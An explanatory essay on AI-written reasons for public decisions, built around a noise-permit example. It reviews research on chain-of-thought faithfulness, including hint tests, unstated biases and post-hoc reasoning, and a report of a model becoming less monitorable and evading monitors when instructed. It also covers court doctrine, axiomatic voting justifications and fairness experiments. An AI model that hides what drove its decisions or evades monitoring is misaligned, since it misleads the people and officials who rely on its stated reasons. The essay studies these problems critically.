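Insisting on explanations may lead to worse decisions. Suppose an opaque program wrongly allows harmful noise in 2 per cent of cases and an explainable one does so in 4 per cent. Over 1,000 permits, choosing the explainable program would expose 20 more streets to harmful noise. Lazar accepts that important enough results can outweigh a lack of legitimacy, and people on those streets might think that avoiding the noise is important enough. But 20 streets would still get harmful noise with the opaque program, and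 their residents would find it much harder to show that the city had made a mistake.

### Explanations that leave people dependent

Pamuk (2025), in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that explanations can give officials and experts more power over the people they are meant to help. A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have changed the result. For example, after refusing a builder a permit, the office might tell him that he would have got it if he had asked to finish at 22:30. This helps him get a permit, but he has to take the advice on trust, and the office gains influence over what he does. Pamuk's more serious example is a child-protection system that tells parents they can keep their child if they move house or give up alcohol. The parents would have little choice but to obey, even if they couldn't find out why moving house mattered.

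Publishing how a model works has a similar drawback, because most people cannot understand the details and must depend on experts, who often work for the company that built the model. Pamuk describes a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores the risk that a child will be mistreated. The county was unusually open about the tool, sharing its methods and much of its data and commissioning outside reviews. But researchers still disagree about whether the tool is racially biased, and no democratic process has resolved the dispute.

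Pamuk instead wants officials to justify the system as a whole, including what they wanted it to achieve, what they told it to optimise, and who gains and loses from it. In 2020, after cancelling exams during the pandemic, the British government used an algorithm to predict school-leaving grades. Almost 40 per cent of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools had the biggest reductions. Because the government had explained its aims, such as limiting grade inflation, the public could trace the results to particular choices. After protests, the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned.

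Pamuk argues that the algorithm would have passed Lazar's tests, because it was properly authorised, followed rules and didn't discriminate on any legally protected ground. The case is good evidence that officials can follow proper procedure and still owe people an account of who loses. But Pamuk may overstate her disagreement with Lazar, who also allows explanations of whole systems and wants officials to reveal the value judgements built into them.

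Her approach has a drawback for individuals. A report showing that the city spreads its late permits fairly would not tell the neighbour what became of his letter. He needs an account of this permit, while residents in general need to know how many late permits the city grants, where, and on what policy. If the software treats a lack of complaints as a sign that noise does little harm, the city will grant more late permits in districts where people rarely complain, a pattern nobody could see from a single permit.

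### Why should the neighbour accept someone else's bargain?

The software's draft may cite Mara's deal as a reason to grant the permit. People normally justify a deal by pointing out that both sides agreed to it. If Mara knowingly accepts the drilling and then complains, the builder can remind her that she agreed. He can't give the neighbour that answer, because the neighbour's quiet wasn't Mara's to trade away. Lazar makes the same point about people who share data with a company that lets it infer things about others.

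The deal isn't even good evidence that the street as a whole gains. Suppose the late nights save the builder 3,000 euros and cause Mara 2,000 euros of harm. If he pays her 2,400 euros, he gains 600 and she gains 400, so both are happy to agree. But if the neighbour also suffers 2,000 euros of harm, the three together are 1,000 euros worse off.

Before the city adopts the deal as policy, it needs reasons that don't depend on the deal. An official could test this by setting the deal aside and asking what other reasons support 23:00. Perhaps the builder has to lay a pipe under a road that he can close only in the evening. The city could give the neighbour that reason, and he could dispute it. If there is no other reason, the builder has in effect paid Mara for an exemption from a rule that also protects the neighbour. A builder with less money would not get the same exemption, so the city would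 also fail to treat like cases alike.

The deal is still relevant because it shows that Mara will receive compensation. The official may reasonably give her loss less weight, provided that she really did accept the hour. The official also has to hear what the noise would do to the neighbour and consider whether fewer nights, quieter machines or a payment would reduce the harm. The neighbour may still lose, but the city will have weighed his sleep and can tell him what it thought was more important.

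Many of the council's rules are themselves bargains between political parties, and they bind the neighbour anyway. But he had a vote in choosing the people who struck those bargains and can vote against them next time, whereas he has no such influence over Mara's agent.

Under the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990, a US federal agency can ask interested groups to negotiate the text of a regulation. The agency then publishes the text as a proposal and takes comments from everyone else before it decides. The city could likewise treat the agents' deal as a proposal.

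### What courts accept as reasons

In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the US Supreme Court reviewed a Securities and Exchange Commission order on the reorganisation of a utility company. The company's managers had bought shares while the Commission was reviewing the reorganisation plans, and the Commission refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company on the same terms as other shareholders. It said that earlier court decisions about managers' duties required this, but the Supreme Court found that they didn't. The Commission also argued in court that its experience of reorganisations supported the order. The justices refused to consider this argument because they would judge the order only on the grounds the Commission had relied on when issuing it.

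The *Chenery* rule matters more now that software can write ten plausible reasons for a permit in seconds. If the neighbour sued under such a rule, the city's lawyers couldn't defend the permit with a reason they had generated for the trial. The city could still reissue the permit with better reasons, though by then the ten nights would probably be over. After the 1943 ruling, the Commission similarly reached the same result again, this time explaining it from its own experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

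Officials may also give a reason at the time that isn't their real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court considered a plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, which Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the Justice Department needed to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that Ross had set out to add the question long before the Justice Department asked for it, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to make the request. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that Ross had the power to add the question and that officials may have unstated reasons as well as stated ones. But he found that the stated reason seemed "contrived", and the Court sent the decision back because the law requires genuine reasons that courts and the public can examine.

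The permit's reasons would be similarly contrived if the office had settled on 23:00 because of Mara's deal and then told its software to write a page about shorter construction times. People can rarely prove this. In the census case, proof required court orders for evidence that officials don't normally have to provide. With software, the office may have kept the instruction it typed. A logged instruction to "write reasons for approving this application" would show that the decision came first, although an official who had honestly weighed the evidence might also ask for help writing up her reasons. Both cases concern federal agencies, so they would help an American neighbour only if his state's courts apply similar rules to cities.

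European law gives some people a right to learn how an automated decision was made. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises case C-203/22, in which an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, and according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, neither is a detailed description of every step.

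The court suggested that the firm might tell the customer how different data would have changed the result, the kind of explanation Pamuk distrusts. If the firm claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data-protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. For systems that people could game, Lazar similarly proposes that elected representatives receive the explanation on the public's behalf.

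The words "actually applied" mean that a firm can't satisfy the court with a justification it thought of later, which fits Lazar's view well. But the right belongs to the person whose data the firm processed, not to the public, so it may be no more help to the neighbour than Article 22.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that are based on certain high-risk AI systems and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, whether or not personal data is involved. If the person believes that such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

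It is harder to say when Article 86 applies. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that a recent amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the obligations for the kinds of system that Article 86 covers, from 2 August 2026 to December 2027. But *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, places the postponed requirements in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on its wording it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. A public body could object that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so no system counts as high-risk yet. A court may have to settle the point. In any case, the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, recruitment and welfare benefits but not permits for building noise, so the neighbour would have to rely on national law for a right to reasons.

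## Do an AI system's stated reasons show how it decided?

Suppose the neighbour does have a right to reasons, and the city sends him the page its permit software wrote. The page may only justify 23:00 without explaining how the city arrived at it, even though it reads like an explanation. Researchers call a system's stated reasons faithful to the degree that they match what produced its output.

### How a language model writes its reasons

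A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. It calculates how likely each possible next piece is, given all the text so far, then adds one and repeats. It produces reasons the same way. If the permit software writes "Approve" and then a page of reasons, those reasons can't have caused the approval, because the software wrote them afterward as text that plausibly follows the word "Approve".

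Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, known as a chain of thought, can affect the answer because the model uses it as input when writing the answer. But the builder's application is still part of the input too. If the builder wrote that the drilling "will cause minimal disturbance", the phrase can push the model towards approval without appearing in the reasoning.

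A model may also write much of its reasoning after it has settled on an answer. Boppana and colleagues measured models' internal activity and found that this happens often, and that the later reasoning has little effect on the answer (cited in Richard Young, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, 2026).

Written reasoning can also fail to correct a flaw in a model's judgment. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how models judge sources and found that they responded to whether a source described its methods in the right style but hardly distinguished impossible statistics from valid ones. Four models did this whether or not they reasoned first. A permit program with the same flaw could accept a professional-looking noise survey with impossible figures, then write a sensible-sounding justification for its decision.

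### The hint test

Researchers can't directly look up what caused a model's answer, so they plant a cause and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. The faithfulness rate is the share of answers switched to the hinted option in which the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

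Turpin and colleagues established this kind of test in 2023, showing that suggested answers could sway models whose reasoning never mentioned them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which recounts both studies, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer, so the neighbour shouldn't trust an explanation more for being thorough.

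Young then tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in the intended direction 10,276 times, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models didn't consistently acknowledge hints more often.

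How often models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on its supposed source. They acknowledged 79.4 per cent of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 53.9 per cent of those presented as a professor's opinion, and 35.5 per cent of those presented as the model's own answer in an earlier conversation. The last figure is worrying for a permit office, because software with access to its own past decisions might follow them without mentioning them.

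These percentages depend heavily on what researchers count as acknowledging a hint. Young mainly used another language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method, which counted almost any mention of the hint, gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent and raised the rate for the professor hint from 53.9 to 97.3 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, almost twice its score in Chen and colleagues' test. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a newer version of the model and looser criteria may explain the gap. There is good evidence that reasoning often omits what changed an answer, but not for any single estimate of how often.

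*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. For example, a hint might lead a model to re-examine option C and find an argument that then determines its answer. Its reasoning would correctly report the argument but omit what prompted the second look. An official might likewise reread a file because a colleague seemed doubtful, then cite only the reasons found in the file.

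### Reasons that stay in the working

The city would probably send the neighbour the software's final statement, not its chain of thought. Young examined each kind of text in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a wrong hint. In 55.4 per cent of them, words related to the hint appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer. They appeared in both in 32.4 per cent of cases and in neither in 11.8 per cent. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93 per cent of its chains of thought but in none of its 819 answers.

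This probably overstates how much the models left out. Young searched for words such as "consistent" and "evaluation", which can easily appear by chance in reasoning thousands of words long. The models also only had to select an answer, so a short reply needn't mention the professor. A permit has to state reasons, and software might disclose more when asked for them. But a city that keeps only the final page would discard the text most likely to reveal an improper influence.

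### Grounds that nobody mentions

Permit software is unlikely to encounter a planted hint, but it will process names, addresses and styles of writing. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university applications. They made pairs of applications that differed in one attribute, such as the applicant's gender or religion, and checked which attributes shifted decisions. They counted a bias as unstated if the models cited the attribute in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

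They found such biases in every model. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the decisions that changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

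All the gender biases favoured women, and the racial ones favoured minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues caution that something else in the applications may partly explain the direction of the biases, since changing a name can change what the rest of a CV suggests. The effects were also small, so most decisions stayed the same. But these results matter more than the hint tests for anyone checking whether a decision was legal, because either of Claude's explanations would look reasonable on its own, and an official would see the problem only by comparing the two.

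### Evidence that explanations are informative

Stated reasons still have some value. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave other models a system's answer to one question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and asked them to predict its answer about a slightly different patient. The other models did this both with and without the system's explanation.

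Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain from a model's explanation is the percentage by which it reduces errors in predicting the model's behaviour. If predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, errors fall from 30 to 21 per cent, a gain of 30 per cent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. Mayne and colleagues report that *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which used human predictors as well as models, also had positive results.

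But most of this benefit seems to come from a sensible account of the case, which another model could also write. When Mayne and colleagues swapped in an explanation by an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain for the GPT-5 family fell only from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent. The difference suggests, as they conclude, that models have some knowledge of their own workings. Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, led every predictor to the wrong answer.

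### Is the reasoning becoming harder to read?

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well someone reading a model's reasoning can detect what the model is doing. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI called the decrease "substantial" in the model's system card, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

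The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, so they don't show that it gives false reasons in ordinary work. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. But an institution can't assume that newer models will give more honest reasons just because they make better decisions. Anthropic reported in June that its model Mythos 5 reasoned more densely than earlier models and didn't always put its reasoning about being graded into words.

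Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that runs calculations through the same layers several times before the model writes the next piece of text. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried mainly that other companies would take the technique further, until humans could not read any of a model's reasoning. A city that bought such a model might get only the reasons the model writes for readers.

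### Are people any better?

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't report what influenced them. In one of their studies, shoppers chose between identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the pair furthest to the right. They said they had chosen for quality and denied that position had mattered. In later experiments on choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Many didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

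The neighbour may therefore be asking software for something no official could give him. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose psychological research Emma Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society, similarly think people object to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

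In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill opposes the double standard argument and breaks it into two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from AI than from humans.

The experiments on people give the first premise limited support. Choosing stockings is a quick matter of taste, while an official who applies a noise code works through written criteria and may have to defend each one. A similar doubt applies to the hint tests, because they use multiple-choice questions and permit software does a different kind of task.

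The second premise is weaker. If officials and software are equally opaque, the city might have reason to demand more from both. Software may also be easier to improve than an official's self-knowledge. And a hidden bias in a program affects every permit in the city, not just the files on one official's desk. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, likewise argue that algorithms should meet a higher standard in some situations.

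### Can a machine answer for its reasons?

Defenders of human decisions can also reply that an official's reasons can be useful even if they don't perfectly record her thoughts. People can question her, hold her to those reasons in later cases, and punish her if she lied. Suppose she decides on a hunch and then writes that the builder may work late because he can close the road only in the evening. If she has to apply the same reason to the next builder, it governs her later decisions even though it didn't produce the first one.

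A model's answers to questions about its reasoning are poor evidence of how it decided. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, put misleading hints into questions for 11 models. The models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in 20.7 per cent of trials, but when Mehta asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they answered yes in 99.4 per cent. The first figure includes trials where the hint had no effect, so it doesn't measure how often the models disclosed hints that influenced them. Mehta concedes that the models may have answered yes afterwards just because they were asked. In a separate test, models told to look for hints reported them in 68.2 per cent of questions that had none.

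The city can question a machine more effectively than an official, because it can run the same case again with one detail changed. It might run the builder's file 100 times with the phrase "minimal disturbance" and 100 times without it. If the software recommends approval 60 times with the phrase and 40 times without, the phrase almost certainly affects the recommendation, regardless of the stated reasons. Nobody can do this to an official, who would remember the file. But the test is possible only if the supplier has kept the version of the software that wrote the draft and someone suspects the phrase. Arcuschin and colleagues had another model suggest what to test, and they acknowledge that their method misses any bias that model doesn't suggest.

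It is harder to hold a model to its stated reasons than an official. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a moral dilemma in which a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. The model chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. An official who did this would be expected to explain the inconsistency, but a model that handles each file separately has no memory of the principle it gave last time. The city could store its software's stated reasons and regularly test them on mirrored cases like this one. It would have to repeat the tests whenever the supplier replaced the model, because the new one might follow different principles.

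Software can't be punished in the way a person can, since it has no job or reputation to lose. In Mehta's experiment, telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the share that mentioned the hint only from 20.7 to 21.8 per cent, which could easily be chance. Developers can retrain a model, but Young reports that in work by Chen and colleagues, rewarding correct answers improved faithfulness only modestly. It would make more sense to penalise the supplier, who would then have a reason to care whether the stated reasons are true. The buyer could, for instance, withhold payment if the software fails too many of the mirrored tests.

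### When do reasons need to be faithful?

Whether the city can use unfaithful reasons depends on what it uses them for. The reasons must be faithful if an official reads them to check that the software ignored the builder's nationality, because a biased program can produce reasons that never mention it. They must also be faithful if she wants to know whether the software considered the neighbour's letter, or if a builder who was refused a permit wants to know what to change. Otherwise, he may spend money on quieter machines that make no difference to the decision.

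Faithfulness matters much less if the page only has to show that the rules permit the outcome. Suppose the noise code allows work until 23:00 on up to ten nights if the noise at the nearest bedroom stays below 55 decibels. The neighbour can count the nights and check the measurements, and if both are within the limits, the permit complies with that rule however the software arrived at it. Readers can also check some proofs without trusting whoever wrote them. Courts may still reject a ground that the city thought of only after it had decided.

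But a rule that permits 23:00 usually permits 22:00 as well. The neighbour accepts that the city was allowed to choose the later hour but wants to know why it did, and a list of satisfied conditions doesn't explain that. The more discretion the rules leave, the more the city needs either reasons from the software that reflect how it decided or an official who makes the choice herself.

Correct reasons can also hide unequal treatment. The software might refuse builders with foreign names whenever their noise survey is a day out of date, but overlook the same defect for everyone else. Every refusal would cite a real rule and a real defect, so an official who checked the refusals one at a time would find nothing wrong. To detect the bias, she would have to compare the refusals with the approvals, or change the names and run the files again.

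## What kinds of justification can people check and accept?

Readers can test each step of a proof, so it doesn't matter whether an official, the builder or a program wrote it, or whether it matches how they reached the answer. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups decide, have worked out how to write such proofs for voting results.

Some justifications of voting results are proofs that start from axioms, which are basic principles of fair voting. Theorists traditionally used axioms to choose a voting rule before anyone voted. *Axioms Should Explain Solutions* (Procaccia, 2019) argued for also using axioms to explain particular results to the people affected. *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving* (Boixel and Endriss, 2020) then described a program that searches for these explanations.

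### A tie that two voters can check

Suppose the city lets Mara and the neighbour decide when the ten late nights will fall. Option a is two working weeks in a row, and option b is every Friday for ten weeks. Mara prefers a and the neighbour prefers b, but they agree on two principles. One is to treat voters alike, so it doesn't matter who cast which vote. The other is to treat options alike, so if a and b trade places on every ballot, they also trade places in the result.

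Suppose that a alone won. Suppose we then swap the options on both ballots, so that Mara votes for b and the neighbour votes for a. If the options are treated equally, b alone must now win. But each option still has one vote, so if the voters are treated equally, the result must be the same as before, and a alone must win. This is a contradiction, so a can't have won alone. The same argument rules out b winning alone, and since something has to win, a and b must tie.

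Mara and the neighbour still need a way to break the tie, such as tossing a coin. But if the city's software announced that option a had won outright, the neighbour could show in a few lines that this result broke a principle they both accepted.

Boixel and Endriss give a similar example with a third option that both voters rank last. They rule it out using the principle that an option can't win if everyone prefers the same alternative to it. The other two options then tie.

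### Principles and the cases that apply them

Boixel and Endriss define a justification as a set of general principles that the audience accepts, together with particular applications of them, called instances. Here the principles are to treat voters alike and options alike, and the instances are the two swaps. The instances must together force the result, and every one of them must be needed. At least one voting rule must also satisfy all the principles, because contradictory principles could justify any result. Boixel and Endriss prove that under these conditions the same principles cannot justify two different results of the same election.

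Suppose three residents rank options a, b and c. Two rank a first, b second and c third, and the other ranks them in reverse. One of the first two ballots is the opposite of the third, so those two cancel out and would leave all three options tied. The remaining ballot would elect a on its own. Under another principle, if some options win in both of two groups, those options win when the groups vote together, so a wins.

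But different principles can lead to different results. Suppose the third resident instead ranks b first, then c, then a. Two of the three residents prefer a to both b and c, so a wins under the principle that a majority favourite should always win. The Borda rule gives each option 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, which leaves a and b tied on 4. The mathematician H. Peyton Young proved that only the Borda rule satisfies a set of four principles, including the ones about opposite ballots and overlapping winners, so someone who accepts all four can justify the tie.

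A city that wanted option a to win could read the ballots and then choose the principle that favours a. People could prevent this by agreeing on the principles before they vote. Boixel and Endriss describe a group that ranks its principles in advance, then picks whichever result it can justify from the best set of principles under that ranking.

People may also disagree about the principles themselves. If the neighbour sleeps five metres from the drill and Mara sleeps thirty metres away, he may not see why their votes should count equally. Rankings can't show how much more he would suffer. *Axiomatic Choice* (2025) considers groups in which each person accepts a decision only if it obeys her own principle, and looks for rules whose decisions as many people as possible will accept. But anyone whose principle is violated still hasn't received a reason she accepts.

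### A bargain with three packages

Similar reasoning can justify a bargain. Suppose the agents score three packages by how much Mara and the builder value them. Package A is the ten-night deal, B has fewer nights, and C has more. If either side refuses, the builder gets 2 points and Mara gets 1.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the outcome with the largest product of the two sides' gains, where a side's gain is how much better off it is than if it had refused.

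| Package | Builder's value | Mara's value | Builder's gain | Mara's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 8 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

A wins under Nash's rule, and anyone can check the arithmetic. The result doesn't depend on the scale either side uses. If Mara doubled all her scores, the products would be 16, 12 and 0, and A would still win. So nobody has to decide whether one of Mara's points is worth as much as one of the builder's.

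Nash derived the rule from four axioms. The parties shouldn't settle for an outcome if another is better for both. If their positions are identical, they should gain equally. Changing the scale used to measure either party's utility shouldn't change the outcome, and neither should removing options they wouldn't have chosen.

These axioms lead to A in a few steps. Divide the builder's gains by 4 and Mara's by 2, which only changes their scales. A now gives each of them a gain of 1, B gives the builder 0.5 and Mara 1.5, and C gives them 1.5 and 0. Imagine that they could divide gains in any way that added up to 2 or less. Their positions would be identical, so they should take 1 each. None of the real packages adds up to more than 2, so the real choice is the imagined one with some options removed. A is still available, so they should still choose it.

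This argument has a gap. Nash's axioms single out his rule only if the set of outcomes is convex, meaning that any mixture of two possible outcomes is also possible, and three separate packages don't form a convex set. Mara and the builder could fill the gap by allowing lotteries, such as a coin toss between A and B, and valuing each lottery at its average. On the new scales, no lottery between the packages adds up to more than 2 either, so A still wins.

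Allowing lotteries can change the result in other cases. If the only two packages gave the two sides gains of 4 and 1 or 1 and 4, both products would be 4 and the packages would tie under the rule. With lotteries, the rule would select a coin toss between them, which gives each side an average gain of 2.5 and a product of 6.25.

### What the arithmetic leaves open

Readers can't tell from the calculation whether the agents reported the values truthfully. A is worth 3 points to Mara, but if her agent reports only 2, A's product falls to 4 and B wins, which gives Mara 4 points instead of 3. Her agent could get the same result by claiming that refusal is worth 2.5 to her. A signed log could prove which numbers the agent submitted, but not that they were true.

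The agents may also have left out a better package. Suppose quieter machines would allow a package worth 5 to the builder and 4 to Mara. Each would gain 3, so the product of their gains would be 9 and the new package would beat A. The proof for A would still be correct for the three packages on the list. Letting either side add options would help, as with the residents' vote.

Someone may also reject the rule and prefer one that makes the lower of the two scores as high as possible. That rule would pick B, whose lower score is 4, over A, whose lower score is 3. It requires comparing Mara's points with the builder's, which Nash avoided, but a person who cares about equality may think the comparison is worth making. The neighbour has a more basic objection, because none of the products include his sleep.

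### Long proofs and slow searches

A proof that justifies the outcome of a vote can be too long to read. *Explainable Voting* (Peters, Procaccia and colleagues, 2020) shows that proving a result under the Borda rule can take a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of options, so doubling the options roughly quadruples the proof's length. It also shows that, with the axioms it uses, almost every election with many voters needs a proof that grows this fast. For the plurality rule, which elects the option with the most first-place votes, the length grows only in proportion to the number of options.

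An explanation whose length grows with the square of the number of options may not be a problem for people choosing between three timetables. But Peters and colleagues also discuss a system that recommends which of several hundred charities should receive a food donation, based on predictions of how the people involved would vote. With 300 charities, the square is 90,000, and they call an explanation of quadratic length "a nonstarter" for this system.

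Finding a proof can also take a long time. Boixel and Endriss's program took between 5 and 30 minutes to find all the minimal justifications for one result with three voters and three options. The search has to cover other elections the same people could have held, including ones where some of them don't vote. The number of possible elections grows from 342 with up to three voters and three options to about 150 billion with up to eight voters and four options.

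Sometimes the principles don't justify the expected result. Three people can rank three options in 216 ways, and in 204 of these, one option beats each of the others by a majority. Boixel and Endriss tried to justify choosing that option without assuming that such an option should win. Their program found a justification in 168 cases and none in the other 36.

Nardi, Boixel and Endriss (2022) present a faster method in *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions*, and consider it efficient enough for decisions of real practical interest. The Guide to Experiments in COMSOC, a catalogue of research on computational social choice, lists one of their experiments as having four candidates and five to eight voters. That is enough voters for a small committee, but perhaps not for everyone on Mara's street.

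*Explainability in Mechanism Design* (2022), a survey, describes related methods for matching people with places or partners and for dividing things fairly. For elections with several winners, *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) recommends price systems, which give voters imaginary money to spend on the winners they support. Readers can use these systems to measure each voter's influence, whereas with a standard axiom they can only check whether a result satisfies it.

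### Robot courts

People may reject a sound justification and accept a poor one, so researchers have also studied what makes decisions seem fair. In the first experiment in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022), 1,710 Americans read about a man who loses a legal case and is refused either a refund for a camera, bail, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent. The experiment also varied whether the man had a hearing and whether people could follow how the decision-maker had weighed the facts.

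Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. Their ratings averaged 0.47 points lower when an algorithm decided. A hearing raised ratings by 0.30 points, and a process that people could follow raised them by 0.31.

A second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail case. Using an algorithm lowered ratings by 0.58 points, while a hearing raised them by 0.29 and an understandable process by 0.30. An algorithm that offered both would therefore be rated about the same as a human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues suggest that courts could close the gap this way, but a human judge who offered both would still be rated clearly higher.

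In the second experiment, a hearing raised ratings for both humans and algorithms, by 0.36 and 0.23 points respectively. The difference between these increases could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues also estimated why people preferred human judges. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of the gap, beliefs about how thoroughly the judge had considered the facts for 27 per cent, and the sense that John could voice his arguments for only 2 per cent. These estimates rest on strong assumptions, since the experimenters didn't vary the beliefs themselves.

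The experiments don't show how people respond to reasons for a decision. In the understandable version, the decision-maker used a flowchart that let anyone see how each factor affected the result. John could learn how much his risk of fleeing mattered without learning why it justified keeping him in jail. The participants also had nothing at stake and took part in 2020 and 2021, before most people had used an AI chatbot.

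### Other evidence on human and machine decisions

Other surveys also found a preference for humans. In a 2018 Pew survey cited in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), 42 per cent of Americans thought it acceptable to use automated risk scores for people up for parole, while 56 per cent didn't. *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* reports that people thought judges who relied on their own expertise were fairer than judges who used AI. But Black participants rated legitimacy and procedural justice higher than White and Hispanic participants. They may have hoped that AI would limit the discretion of biased judges.

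The evidence is mixed, as *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?* notes in a review of earlier studies. *For Me or Against Me?* argues that people who get bad news may see an AI system as fairer than a human, and therefore accept its decision more readily. John also got bad news, yet readers thought the human was fairer, possibly because they were judging a stranger's loss. Someone who loses their own case may suspect that the judge disliked them, and find it easier to believe that a program didn't.

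### Reasons that contain no information

People sometimes comply with a request because it comes with something that sounds like a reason. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues had someone ask people at a photocopier to let them go first with five pages. Sixty per cent agreed when the person gave no reason, and 94 per cent agreed when the person said they were in a rush. But 93 per cent also agreed when the person said "because I have to make copies", which is no reason to go first, since everyone at a photocopier has to make copies.

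When the person had twenty pages, only 24 per cent agreed when given no reason, and the empty reason didn't raise that figure. A genuine reason raised it to 42 per cent. So people may pay more attention when they have more to lose, which is encouraging for Mara and the neighbour. Still, a permit could easily contain the sentence "Work may continue until 23:00 because the applicant needs to work late", and a busy reader might not notice that it explains nothing.

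Malin Eiband and colleagues tested empty explanations in an app that recommends food. They reported in 2019 that such explanations may produce about as much trust as real ones. But the study had only 30 participants, divided into three groups, so it could easily have missed a difference.

### Why acceptance isn't enough

An institution could use these findings to make its decisions more popular without making them fairer. In the robot-court stories, a hearing raised the ratings even though John always lost. The city could let the neighbour speak to its permit software for ten minutes, delete the recording and send him a polite page of reasons. If he believed the software had considered what he said, he might accept the permit. He would be wrong about how the city had treated him, so his acceptance wouldn't make the procedure fair.

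The city could make a similar mistake with accuracy. If people distrust the software because they think it makes mistakes, the city can fix the mistakes or pay for advertisements that call the software accurate. Both might raise the software's ratings, but only fixing the mistakes helps residents whose cases it would otherwise get wrong.

People can also reject a decision that deserves acceptance. Mara might dislike or misunderstand the three-sentence proof that her vote and the neighbour's produced a tie, but the result would still follow from principles she had agreed to. If legitimacy depended on her acceptance, she could make the result illegitimate by refusing to read the proof.

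Acceptance still matters. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that people obey the law partly because they see it as fair, but acknowledge that people may believe a procedure is fair when it is unfair. Widespread distrust can be a useful warning, particularly if it comes from the people a system treats worst. But an institution that adjusts its procedures until complaints stop may lose that warning.

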